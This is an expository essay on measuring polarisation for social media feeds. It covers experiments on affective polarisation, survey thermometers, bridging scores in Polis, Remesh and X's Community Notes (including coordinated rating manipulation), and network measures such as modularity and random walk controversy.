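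To test whether hostility causes something else, researchers have to change people's hostility and see whether the other thing changes too. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, did this in five surveys. In four, participants played three rounds of a trust game with someone they believed was from the other party. The researchers randomly decided whether this partner sent a large part of the money or nothing, and led participants to think their party was the reason.

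Participants whose partners trusted them felt much warmer towards the other party and less uncomfortable about dealing with its members. Their support for democratic norms did not change, and neither did their loyalty to their own party's representatives, even when the survey showed them how their member of Congress had voted. To check whether the results were peculiar to the game, Broockman and colleagues used a different method in the fifth survey. They corrected false beliefs about the other party and asked people to think about a friend who supports that party.

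Their explanation is that general feelings matter when people have little else to go on, as with a question about a hypothetical neighbour. When people judge a real politician, they can also consider the politician's record and the state of the economy. *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with 8,385 participants and three other ways of reducing hostility.

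The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* summarises opposing evidence from an experiment in nine democracies. One third of the participants read that supporters of their favourite party and their least-liked party have a lot in common, then wrote down at least three similarities. In six countries, this raised warmth towards the least-liked group by three to ten points. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, it also made people less willing to discriminate and improved either their support for democratic rights or their openness to compromise. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that polarisation does cause intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms.

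That conclusion is stronger than the results support. Italians grew warmer towards their opponents but gave less democratic answers to some questions. In France, where listing similarities did not clearly raise warmth, people still became slightly less inclined to avoid opponents. The exercise may therefore affect other attitudes directly rather than by raising warmth. Support for aggression didn't change in the pooled results.

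In the United States, the exercise had no effect on attitudes to democracy, which agrees with the American studies. Berntzen suggests that hostility there may be too entrenched for a short exercise to shift. But Broockman and colleagues shifted it substantially and still found no effect on these attitudes, so a weak exercise can't be the whole explanation. They measured attitudes straight away and mostly reduced hostility instead of increasing it, so hostility might still affect attitudes more slowly, or when it rises.

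A platform evaluating its feed can reasonably use a feeling thermometer to measure how people feel about each other and how willing they are to mix. At least in the United States, it still has to ask separately about democratic rules and violence.

### How stable are the answers?

Events can change thermometer ratings regardless of what a feed shows. *Election 2024 Report*, from the Polarization Research Lab, tracked Americans' ratings after the presidential election. After losing, Democrats rated their own party lower than before, though still at 75.9. Republicans rated Democrats higher than before, but still at only 30.3. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran its later surveys just before the election and just before the inauguration, but its control group was exposed to the same news, so the comparison between groups remained fair.

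Translation is a subtler problem. Kasper and colleagues used a Dutch survey whose English version asks how "sympathetic" people find each party, but the Dutch word is closer to "likeable". The international surveys ask how much people like or dislike each party. In the nine-country experiment, the questions about aggression formed a consistent set in Britain but a much less consistent one in Brazil, where people who agreed with one were less likely to agree with the others. Brazilians also rated supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, then the president, rather than supporters of his party, because he had changed parties so often that a party name would have meant little. These differences make it safer to compare changes within a country than scores between countries.

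Survey results also depend on who answers. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 completed the last. Of the final sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Drop-out did not differ between the groups with changed feeds and the control group, which makes the comparison between them more reliable, but it doesn't make the average score a good estimate for the country. If the most hostile people stop answering first, average hostility will appear to fall even if nobody has changed their mind.

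Short questions inside the feed are an alternative to long surveys. *Bridging Systems* (2023) takes up a proposal by Stray to put the feeling thermometer in the feed and link each answer to the posts the user has just seen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used both an opening survey of about 20 minutes and a question in the feed, "At the moment, how do you feel about" the other party, with a slider from 0 to 100. To avoid tiring participants, the researchers waited at least ten minutes before repeating a type of question and halved the chance of another survey that day.

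The short version measures something slightly different, a passing mood, and it asks only about the other party, so it can't be used to calculate the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Its slider's midpoint was labelled "No feeling at all", whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge labelled the midpoint neutral. Someone with strong but mixed feelings might choose 50 on one scale but not the other.

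Each week, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge put one of five questions, chosen at random, into people's feeds. Its thermometer ran only from 0 to 10, so a two-degree shift on a 100-degree scale would be a shift of 0.2 points. The average moves that far if one person in five answers one point higher. The in-feed questions showed no significant effects, which the researchers think may be due to the low response rate.

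If answers have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and 1,000 people reply in each of two groups, a true difference of two degrees is only just distinguishable from chance. With 200 people in each group, the survey would usually miss it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, an earlier plan, proposed showing questions about the other party to only half of the participants, to check whether being asked them influences later answers. A large platform could collect enough replies to detect such a small difference, but it would still have no answers from people who scroll past the question.

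## Can votes and likes show what people on different sides both value?

Platforms can collect millions of votes and likes without asking anyone to fill in a survey. But a simple count doesn't show who gave them, so a post with 1,000 likes may have pleased only one side. A bridging score measures an item's diverse approval, meaning how much approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other.

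Suppose a feed has two camps of equal size. A post attacking a politician gets likes from 90% of one camp and 10% of the other, while a post about claiming a tax refund gets likes from 45% of each. A ranking by likes puts the attack first, because 50% of all users liked it against 45% for the tax post. A rule that requires approval from both camps puts the tax post first. Rules of this kind that are in use differ in how they identify the camps and how they combine the camps' approval.

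### Polis and Remesh

Polis is an open-source platform for large public discussions, and Taiwan drew on it when setting its policy on ride-hailing. Participants write short comments and vote on each other's, choosing to agree, disagree or pass. The software fills each gap in the table of votes with the average vote for that comment. It then draws a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together, and sorts them into clusters. A comment's score is the product of its approval rates:

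Polis score = approval rate in cluster 1 × approval rate in cluster 2 × …

Remesh is a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya. It typically works with groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Its score is the lowest approval rate among those groups.

Under both rules, a comment that one group rejects outright scores zero or close to it. The rules can disagree when the groups differ in size, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues show in *The Structure of Bridging*. In their example, 100 people form a group of 70 and a group of 30, and 60 of the 100 approve a comment. The approvers could be spread across the groups in different ways:

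| | 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve | 30 of the 70 and all of the 30 approve |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60% and 60% | 43% and 100% |
| Polis score | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.43 × 1.00 = 0.43 |
| Remesh score | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Overall approval is 60% in both columns, but Polis gives the right-hand column the higher score and Remesh the left. With group sizes and overall approval fixed, Polis's product is highest when the same number of people approve in each group. This also creates the most pairs of approvers from opposite groups (30 × 30 = 900 on the right and 42 × 18 = 756 on the left). Remesh's score, the lowest approval rate in any group, is highest when the same proportion of each group approves.

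The better rule depends on the purpose. In peace talks, where either side can walk out, 43% support in the larger group may not be enough for an agreement, so Remesh's rule seems safer. A platform looking for posts that many pairs of opponents both support has more reason to use the product rule.

### Many divides instead of one

Each of these scores depends on a single way of dividing the participants. People discussing a minimum wage might divide by party or by whether they run a business, and a comment could bridge one divide but not the other.

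Blair and colleagues use a survey from the 2007 French presidential election to show how badly candidates can be ranked when voters are divided into clusters in only one way. The 2,836 voters surveyed marked every candidate they approved of. Of these, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, and his supporters held varied views about the other candidates. Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12, presumably because he did badly in one of the clusters it happened to form. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although her supporters were fewer and more alike.

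Blair and colleagues instead let every comment define its own divide. To score comment X, a platform takes another comment, Y, and separates the people who approve Y from those who don't. It works out how well X does across that split, repeats this for all the other comments and averages the results. They call this a mean split.

In an example with six voters, voters 1 to 4 approve X, voters 1 and 5 approve Y, and voter 6 approves neither.

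- To score X, split the voters by Y. One of the two people who approve Y also approves X (1/2), and so do three of the four who don't approve Y (3/4). The product is 3/8 and the lowest rate is 1/2.
- To score Y, split them by X. One of the four people who approve X also approves Y (1/4), and so does one of the two who don't approve X (1/2). The product is 1/8 and the lowest rate is 1/4.

X therefore scores higher under either rule. Blair and colleagues prove that a score must take this averaged form if it meets three conditions: it treats all voters alike, it stays the same when every voter is duplicated, and its value on two merged sets of comments is the average of its values on each set, weighted by their size. The last condition nearly assumes an average from the start, so the proof is a weaker argument for mean splits than the French example.

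A mean split still needs a rule for combining the two approval rates, and Polis's product has an odd property here. If 30 people approve X on each side of a split, the product is 0.43 when the sides have 70 and 30 members but 0.36 when they have 50 each. Only the people who don't approve X have changed sides. Pairwise disagreement, one of the two measures that Blair and colleagues recommend, avoids this by using shares of all voters:

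score across one split = 4 × (share of all voters who approve X and Y) × (share of all voters who approve X but not Y)

With 30 approvers on each side, this gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36 whatever the size of the sides. For the six voters, X scores 4 × 1/6 × 3/6 = 1/3 and Y scores 4 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/9. The name comes from another method that produces the same ranking. It takes every pair of people who approve X, finds the share of comments on which they vote differently, and adds up these shares. The total is proportional to the averaged score, so the score almost literally measures approval by people who usually disagree.

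The other measure, *p*-mean bridging, keeps Remesh's concern for equal proportions but lets the platform decide how strict to be:

score across one split = [*w* × *a*₁^*p* + (1 − *w*) × *a*₂^*p*]^(1/*p*)

Here *w* is the first group's share of all voters, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the approval rates in the two groups. When *p* is 1, the result is the overall approval rate. As *p* falls, the group with the lower approval rate counts for more. At minus infinity, only the lowest rate matters, as with Remesh. In the example with 70 and 30 people, the even spread of approvers scores 0.60 for every value of *p*. The uneven spread scores 0.60 when *p* is 1, 0.52 when *p* is −1 and 0.43 at minus infinity.

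### How the scores behave on real votes

The choice of measure can change which candidate ranks first. In a similar French survey from 2002, Lionel Jospin ranked first by pairwise disagreement, with 40% approval. Jean-Pierre Chevènement ranked first by Polis's method and by the *p*-mean at its strictest setting, with 30% approval but more varied supporters. Pairwise disagreement rises with the square of the approval rate, so Chevènement's supporters would have had to disagree with each other almost 1.8 times as much as Jospin's for him to match Jospin's score. The level of disagreement within each candidate's supporters varied far less than that from candidate to candidate.

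Another problem is that most people in online discussions vote on only a few of the comments. In the public Polis datasets that Blair and colleagues studied, the median discussion has 15.5% of the possible votes. To test the effect of missing votes, they hid some of the French votes and compared each method's new ranking with its ranking from the full data. Pairwise disagreement and the *p*-mean changed little, but Polis's method got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained. When they imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show people and kept only a small share of the votes, its ranking tended towards the reverse of its full-data ranking. They formed the clusters all at once, while Polis updates them as votes come in, so the real platform may do somewhat better.

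They also scored a real Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 comments. The *p*-mean gave the top rank to a comment that businesses should pay a living wage, Polis's method to a warning that customers would face higher prices, and pairwise disagreement to a comment calling the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality. Between 59% and 72% of voters approved each of these comments. Nobody recorded what the participants thought of each other afterwards, so the votes aren't enough to determine which choice was best.

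Mean splits count every comment as one divide, so if thirty of fifty comments are about parking, the score mostly measures agreement across views on parking. Someone could presumably exploit this by posting many versions of the same comment. Blair and colleagues expect that important disputes will attract more comments and that moderators will remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest giving trivial comments less weight. Their scores also don't distinguish two hostile camps from a crowd with many scattered opinions.

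Using likes from a feed would be harder still. Polis participants can vote against a comment they dislike, but a user who didn't click "like" on a post may have disagreed with it, scrolled past it or never seen it.

### The Community Notes model

Facebook has tried diverse approval for ranking comments, but the fullest public record of it comes from Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings. Other companies have copied the idea, including Meta, whose *Community Notes* page describes a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

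Community Notes doesn't sort people into groups. It gives every rater and every note a position on a line, with zero in the middle, and predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings, and leniency is how generously a person rates notes compared with others. The last term, the viewpoint match, is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

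In an invented example, one note points out that a photograph of a flooded airport is years old, and another calls a senator's speech on policing dishonest. Ana has a viewpoint of +0.8 and average leniency. Ben has a viewpoint of −0.8 and is slightly lenient.

| Term | Photo note, Ana | Photo note, Ben | Speech note, Ana | Speech note, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
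| Rater's leniency | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Viewpoint match | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | −0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | −0.8 × 0.6 = −0.48 |
| Predicted rating | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | −0.08 |

The model predicts that Ana will give both notes the same rating, the photo note mostly because it is helpful and the speech note mostly because she is on its side.

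The basic rule for publication uses only the note's own numbers, requiring a helpfulness above 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. The photo note passes, with a helpfulness of 0.50 and a viewpoint of 0.1, and the speech note fails on both counts, with 0.10 and 0.6. The 0.40 threshold applies to what remains of a note's ratings after the other three terms have accounted for as much as they can, so it isn't a percentage of raters.

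The system starts with the ratings and has to estimate all the other numbers. It searches for the values that bring predicted and actual ratings closest together, with a penalty for large values. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), this penalty is five times heavier on helpfulness and leniency than on viewpoints. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note's estimated helpfulness rises only when viewpoint can't explain its support.

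This makes it hard for a large majority alone to get a note approved. Suppose 900 people like Ana call the speech note helpful and 100 people like Ben call it unhelpful. Until the end of February 2022, Twitter used a form of majority rule that required about 84% of a note's raters to call it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The speech note would have passed with 90%. Under the current model it fails, and more raters like Ana would hardly help because the viewpoint term already accounts for their support.

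X surrounds this core with other checks, including minimum numbers of ratings, filters for unreliable raters and extra models for particular topics and groups.

### Most notes never get a verdict

The rule is hard to meet. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in data from January 2025, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Columbia Journalism Review explains that notes stay in this last group when raters who disagree about an issue don't come to agree on the note.

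X publishes a much larger share of notes on some subjects than on others. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that it had published 27% of notes about scams and 22% of those about cryptocurrency, but only 7% of notes about immigration or elections and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza. Nearly everyone dislikes being defrauded, so people don't have to overcome a divide to agree on a note about a scam. A feed that ranked posts by a similar score might fill up with consumer warnings and do little to help with the subjects that set groups against each other.

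A lack of raters also keeps notes unpublished. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated notes whose helpfulness was already known. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish only about 1% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as those on X, it failed to publish more than 40% of them in every condition tested, even though all the raters were honest. The researchers also changed some other settings, but missing ratings probably explain much of the difference. A low bridging score is therefore poor evidence that an item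 is divisive, because too few people from one side may have seen it.

### A note's status can change once people see it

Notes that win approval from people on different sides can later lose it. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to lose that status.

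Displaying a note changed how people rated it. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39%. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those whose past ratings were opposite became more negative. This split was wider for notes that later disappeared.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that partisan or strategic rating, rather than poor quality, drove much of the loss. They note that notes generally received more positive than negative ratings after display. When they reran the algorithm without the opposing raters' later ratings, the estimated helpfulness of the lost notes rose. This shows that those ratings mattered, but it doesn't show that the objections were unfair, because leaving out the people who objected to a note would raise almost any note's score. Some notes may have been displayed because their early raters happened to be unusually agreeable.

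The same thing could happen in a feed. A post that rises because a few hundred varied users liked it will reach a much larger audience, and its score could fall as that audience responds. A platform would need to keep updating the score and be careful not to assume that early approval will last.

### Is one line of disagreement enough?

Community Notes places everyone on a single line, so it has the same problem that Blair and colleagues found in Polis. Two people may vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to believe a public health agency.

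Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by refitting the basic model with more than one viewpoint axis. On ratings left out of the fitting, a second axis reduced the prediction error by 6%, and a third added almost nothing. The first axis appears to separate left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. A rater's position on the second axis, estimated from ratings of notes on other subjects, also helped predict how that person would rate notes on COVID and Ukraine. This is good evidence for a second kind of disagreement, but weaker evidence that the disagreement is about trust in institutions.

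A note's position on the second axis is closely related to whether X publishes it. Among notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have had support from both left and right but failed because people who distrust institutions rejected them.

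Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't be enough to publish these notes, because the current rule depends on estimated helpfulness, which is low for them in both versions. X would also have to decide which kind of agreement to require. Requiring support across both divides would be stricter than the current rule, and accepting support across either would be looser. Someone who wants more corrections about vaccines might choose the looser rule, but it could also publish notes that one side of the second divide finds insulting.

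In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes with data on political ideology in 13 countries. The line matched a left–right scale, so the model does detect real political differences. But they argue that requiring agreement across that divide leaves polarising posts without notes around elections, when corrections may matter most.

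### Does the rule change how people rate?

A system that rewards agreement across sides might also make its raters less partisan. Twitter's switch from majority rule to such a system provides some evidence. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. They built a network of who rated whose notes positively or negatively, and measured how neatly it divided into two opposed camps. This alignment score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, which means ratings followed the division between camps less closely, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

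The pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods, which makes it less likely that newcomers caused it. But other things were changing on Twitter at the time, and no comparison group kept the old rule. Ten outside evaluators rated notes from the later period higher on average, but with only 160 notes, the difference could easily have been chance.

Bertani and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the increase in negative ratings. New contributors had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the eventual verdict, and rating a note "not helpful" often took less effort. A rater could justify it by pointing to an obvious flaw, whereas a "helpful" rating usually meant checking that the sources supported the note. But the timing doesn't fit well, because Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, date that requirement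 to September 2022, the last month of the later period.

The reward may have had a different effect later. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the reward was introduced, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial subjects also received fewer notes relative to other subjects. The researchers think minority raters were learning to anticipate the majority. Ratings alone can't rule out that the raters instead became more fair-minded. But people who had been active before the reward was introduced shifted more than people who joined afterwards, as one would expect if the reward had changed their behaviour.

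If raters copy the expected result, diverse approval will seem to grow even though nobody has changed their mind. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, whether or not those judgements match the majority. In their tests, this predicted new ratings better than the existing method.

### Busy raters and organised ones

A bridging score reflects the people who vote, and on Community Notes a small share of them cast most of the votes. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings and found that 20% of raters cast roughly 80% of them. The most active 10% of raters were also the most politically polarised.

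To measure the influence of the busiest raters, Nudo and colleagues removed them and ran X's algorithm again. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (3%) lost their helpful status. That is a small share of the notes, but a large effect for ten people out of 1.3 million. Removing such raters would change some results even if every rating was honest, because someone who has rated thousands of notes provides much of the evidence about where those notes belong on the line. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one person's ratings can count.

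Organised groups are a more serious threat. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, bad-faith raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could keep selected helpful notes from appearing. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-rated notes over the publication threshold. Neither study tested the full system, and X has since added protections against the weakness that Selvam and colleagues described.

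People do try to manipulate bridging scores when the scores control something they care about. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other. Almost a third of displayed notes in the study by Chuai and colleagues disappeared anyway, so the timing of one case doesn't prove that the appeal worked. People would have more reason to manipulate the ranking of a popular feed, because a place at the top would matter more to them than a note under a post.

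### Liking the same post and trusting each other

Even an honest and accurate bridging score describes only how people reacted to an item. It doesn't measure understanding or trust between groups, which bridging is supposed to increase. *Bridging Systems* treats diverse approval as one possible signal among several. It includes a diagram of how bridging might reduce division in society, but presents the diagram as speculation.

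Two groups can like the same post without thinking any better of each other. If someone writes that the government has abandoned their town, supporters of both parties may like the post, each blaming the other party. Feeds also don't usually show users which of their opponents liked a post. Someone who believes the other side wants old people to freeze could like an appeal for heating aid and still believe that, because they never learn that thousands of opponents liked it too.

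The score can also be low for posts that help. A fair account of a rival group's grievance may leave readers less hostile but too uncomfortable to press "like", and it would then score far below a popular dog video.

If people who like bridging posts are warmer towards the other side, that doesn't show the posts made them warmer, since they may have been warmer to begin with. The public Community Notes data can't show this either, because they contain ratings of notes but no survey ratings of how warmly people feel towards the other side. Having a language model guess both parties' approval would fill in missing votes, but not the missing data on feelings. To find out whether these posts change how groups relate, a platform would have to show more of them to some users chosen at random, leave other users' feeds alone, and then ask everyone how they feel about the other side.

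## Can the pattern of ties and exposure show how groups relate?

Platforms record who befriends, follows and reposts whom, and what each person has seen. Researchers use these records to estimate how divided groups are without surveying anyone. The records cover nearly everyone on a platform, which no survey does, but a tie between two people could reflect friendship, habit or a quarrel.

### Networks and opinion spaces

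Researchers usually model users as either a network or an opinion space. In a network, each person is a point, and a line (a tie) joins two people if they are friends or if one follows or reposts the other. In an opinion space, each person has a position, and people with similar views are close together. Polis's map of its voters is an opinion space.

In a hypothetical network, ten people are in two groups of five, and each person has four friends. Of the 20 friendships, 16 are within the groups and 4 are between them. The simplest measure is the share of ties within groups, or homophily, which is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. *Network polarization, filter bubbles, and echo chambers* (Interian, Marzo and colleagues, 2023) points out that this share is hard to interpret when groups differ in size. If a group makes up 10% of a network and its members have half their ties with each other, they strongly prefer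 their own group. The same share for the other 90% would suggest no such preference.

Modularity deals with this by subtracting what chance would produce:

modularity = share of ties within groups − share expected if the ties were random

The random version keeps each person's number of ties but places the ties without regard to group. In the example, both groups have the same number of ties, so half of all random ties would fall within a group. Modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

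Random walk controversy measures how easily someone moving through the network would cross from one side to the other. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, developed it for Twitter, where they drew a tie between two users after at least two retweets on a topic. An algorithm splits the network into two sides, X and Y, and the researchers mark the best-connected users on each. A simulated walker starts from a random user and follows ties at random until it reaches a marked user. After many walks, the score is:

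controversy = P(XX) × P(YY) − P(XY) × P(YX)

The score is P(XX) × P(YY) − P(XY) × P(YX), where P(XY) is the probability that a random walk started in X, given that it ended in Y. If 80% of the walks that end on each side also started there, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If walks cross sides as often as they stay, the score is zero. Garimella and colleagues tested the score on ten contested topics, such as an Indian ban on beef, and ten uncontested ones, such as Mother's Day, and found that it distinguished the two sets well.

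For opinion spaces, the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that researchers have since adapted to opinions on social media. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is:

index = Σ (share of group 1)^(1 + α) × (share of group 2) × distance between them

The sum counts every pair of groups in both directions. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1.6, sets how much extra weight large, like-minded groups receive. Suppose ten people are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, with α at 1. If they are in pairs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the index is 0.08. If they are in two groups of five at 0.25 and 0.75, it is 0.125. The index is higher in the second case because each person shares a position with more people, even though two people picked at random are closer together on average (0.28 apart, against 0.44 in the first case).

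The index measures how far apart people's opinions are, so it is closer to a measure of ideological polarisation than of dislike. The two can move in opposite directions. Bertani and colleagues found that when negative interactions became more common after Twitter changed its rule for publishing Community Notes, raters' estimated positions became less clearly split into two camps.

### When the ties are insults

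Modularity does not depend on whether connected people like each other. If the four ties between the groups are insulting replies instead of friendships, modularity is still 0.3. If the number of insults rises to 16, only half of all ties are within groups and modularity falls to zero. A platform that relied on this score would conclude that the groups were no longer divided, even though they had become more hostile.

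The result can therefore depend on which kind of tie is measured. *Social Media Polarization and Echo Chambers in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) divided Twitter users into ten equal groups by political leaning and ran random walks between them. On the retweet network, walks that started in the two groups at one end of the scale ended in or next to those groups about 80% of the time. Walks on the mention network were much more likely to end far from where they started. People mostly retweet what they agree with, but they also mention opponents, sometimes to attack them.

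In a signed network, each tie is marked as positive or negative. Research on these networks draws on balance theory, which holds that people tend to like their friends' friends and dislike their friends' enemies. *Partitioning signed networks* (Traag, Doreian and Mrvar, 2018) explains that a perfectly balanced network can be split into two camps, with only positive ties inside them and only negative ties between them. Real networks rarely fit this pattern, so researchers look for the split with the fewest negative ties inside camps and positive ties between them.

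Putting minus signs into the ordinary modularity formula doesn't work. Traag and colleagues show that it can favour merging two groups that are friendly inside and hostile to each other. Their solution is to compute modularity separately for positive and negative ties and subtract the second from the first. Applied to the ten people, with each part weighted by its share of the ties, it gives:

| | 4 friendships between groups | 4 insults between groups | 16 insults between groups |
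|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ties within groups | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary modularity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Signed modularity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of ties that are hostile | 0% | 20% | 50% |

Signed modularity rises when the friendships become insults, as it should. But it has the same value for 4 insults as for 16, because it measures how closely hostility follows the division between the groups, not how much hostility there is.

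Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Polarization*, therefore report two numbers. Antagonism is the share of interactions that are negative, as in the last row of the table. Alignment is how closely positive and negative interactions follow the main division:

alignment = 1 − (ties out of place ÷ ties out of place after shuffling the signs)

They measured antagonism and alignment in the forums of *DerStandard*, an Austrian newspaper that shows which users voted each comment up or down. The data covered about 14,800 regular users and 76 million ratings over eight years. Across topics, the two measures were nearly uncorrelated. National elections scored high on both. Migration and COVID-19 drew many negative ratings, but users split less neatly along the forum's usual divide. Users did split along that divide over corruption allegations, but without much conflict.

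Someone who wants constructive conflict may care more about alignment than antagonism. Fraxanet and colleagues argue that when disputes cut across each other, opponents in one dispute may be allies in the next, which gives people a reason to stay civil. If every dispute has the same two sides, that reason disappears. On this view, a forum with many arguments on different topics may be healthier than a quieter one with a single permanent divide.

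Alignment also responds to events outside the platform. On *DerStandard* it rose throughout 2016, after reports of sexual assaults at New Year's Eve celebrations in Cologne, and fell sharply after the 2019 election. A platform that changed its ranking in either period could easily have mistaken the effect of these events for the effect of its change.

The bigger obstacle is that few platforms record who disapproves of whom. According to *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025), earlier research relied mainly on two sites where users label each other friends or foes, and on votes in Wikipedia's administrator elections. More recent studies of Reddit and Twitter infer whether a tie is positive or negative from the wording of posts. This can mislead, because two people who agree that a massacre was horrifying will use very negative words. Even a downvote may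 express disagreement with a comment without dislike of its writer.

### High scores on random networks

Structural scores can also be high when there is no division. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight such scores, including modularity and random walk controversy, on 203 Twitter networks. They then shuffled each network so that every user kept the same number of ties, but to randomly chosen people, and recomputed the scores.

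For tweets about a British election debate, the random walk controversy score was 0.57, and shuffled versions of the network averaged 0.27. For the Finnish hashtag #translaw, the score was higher, at 0.68, but the shuffled versions averaged 0.74, so the real network was less divided than expected by chance.

This has two main causes. Researchers usually have an algorithm find the two sides before they compute a score, and the one used here looks for the split that cuts as few ties as possible. The average network had about 4,000 users with only three ties each, and in a network that sparse, some split will cut few ties by chance. Very popular users make the problem worse for scores based on random walks, because they stop the walk before it can cross to the other side.

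The correction that Salloum and colleagues propose is simple:

corrected score = observed score − average score of the shuffled networks

This gives 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30 for the election debate and 0.68 − 0.74 = −0.06 for #translaw, which reverses their order. To test the correction, the researchers compared the scores with labels based on reading samples of the tweets, measuring accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random walk controversy reached only 0.34 before correction, a much weaker result than expected from the original test on twenty topics. The correction improved accuracy by 38% to 220%, depending on the score. After correction, the choice of score mattered little, and a plain comparison of ties within and between groups was among the best.

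The correction matters most for comparisons over time, because activity on a platform keeps changing. *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017) found that controversy scores rose when a topic attracted more users, and stated that the expected score doesn't depend on the number of users. But Salloum and colleagues found that larger random networks score lower. That bias alone would have lowered scores when more users joined a topic, so it doesn't explain the rise. However, busy periods may also produce more very popular users, who push the score up.

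Even a corrected score is a doubtful target for optimisation. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016) looks for the new ties that would most reduce random walk controversy. A platform could use such a method to recommend accounts, and the score would fall as soon as people accepted the recommendations, whether they then talked, argued or ignored each other. *Bridging Systems* also questions whether existing measures of polarisation are suitable targets.

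### Friendships between rich and poor

One measure of ties between groups already exists for a whole country. In *Social capital I* (2022), Chetty, Jackson and colleagues used 21 billion friendships on Facebook to study how often poorer and richer Americans are friends. Their sample was 72 million users aged 25 to 44. They estimated each person's socioeconomic status from information such as education and neighbourhood income, ranked people against others of the same age, and divided them at the middle. They then computed what they call economic connectedness:

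economic connectedness = share of poorer people's friends who are in the richer half ÷ 0.5

A value of 1 means that poorer people have as many friends in the richer half as they would if class made no difference. Nationally, about 39% of poorer people's friends were in the richer half, compared with the 50% expected if class made no difference, which gives a value of 0.78. Facebook friendships are a better guide to real relationships than retweets, since both people have to agree to them and many know each other offline.

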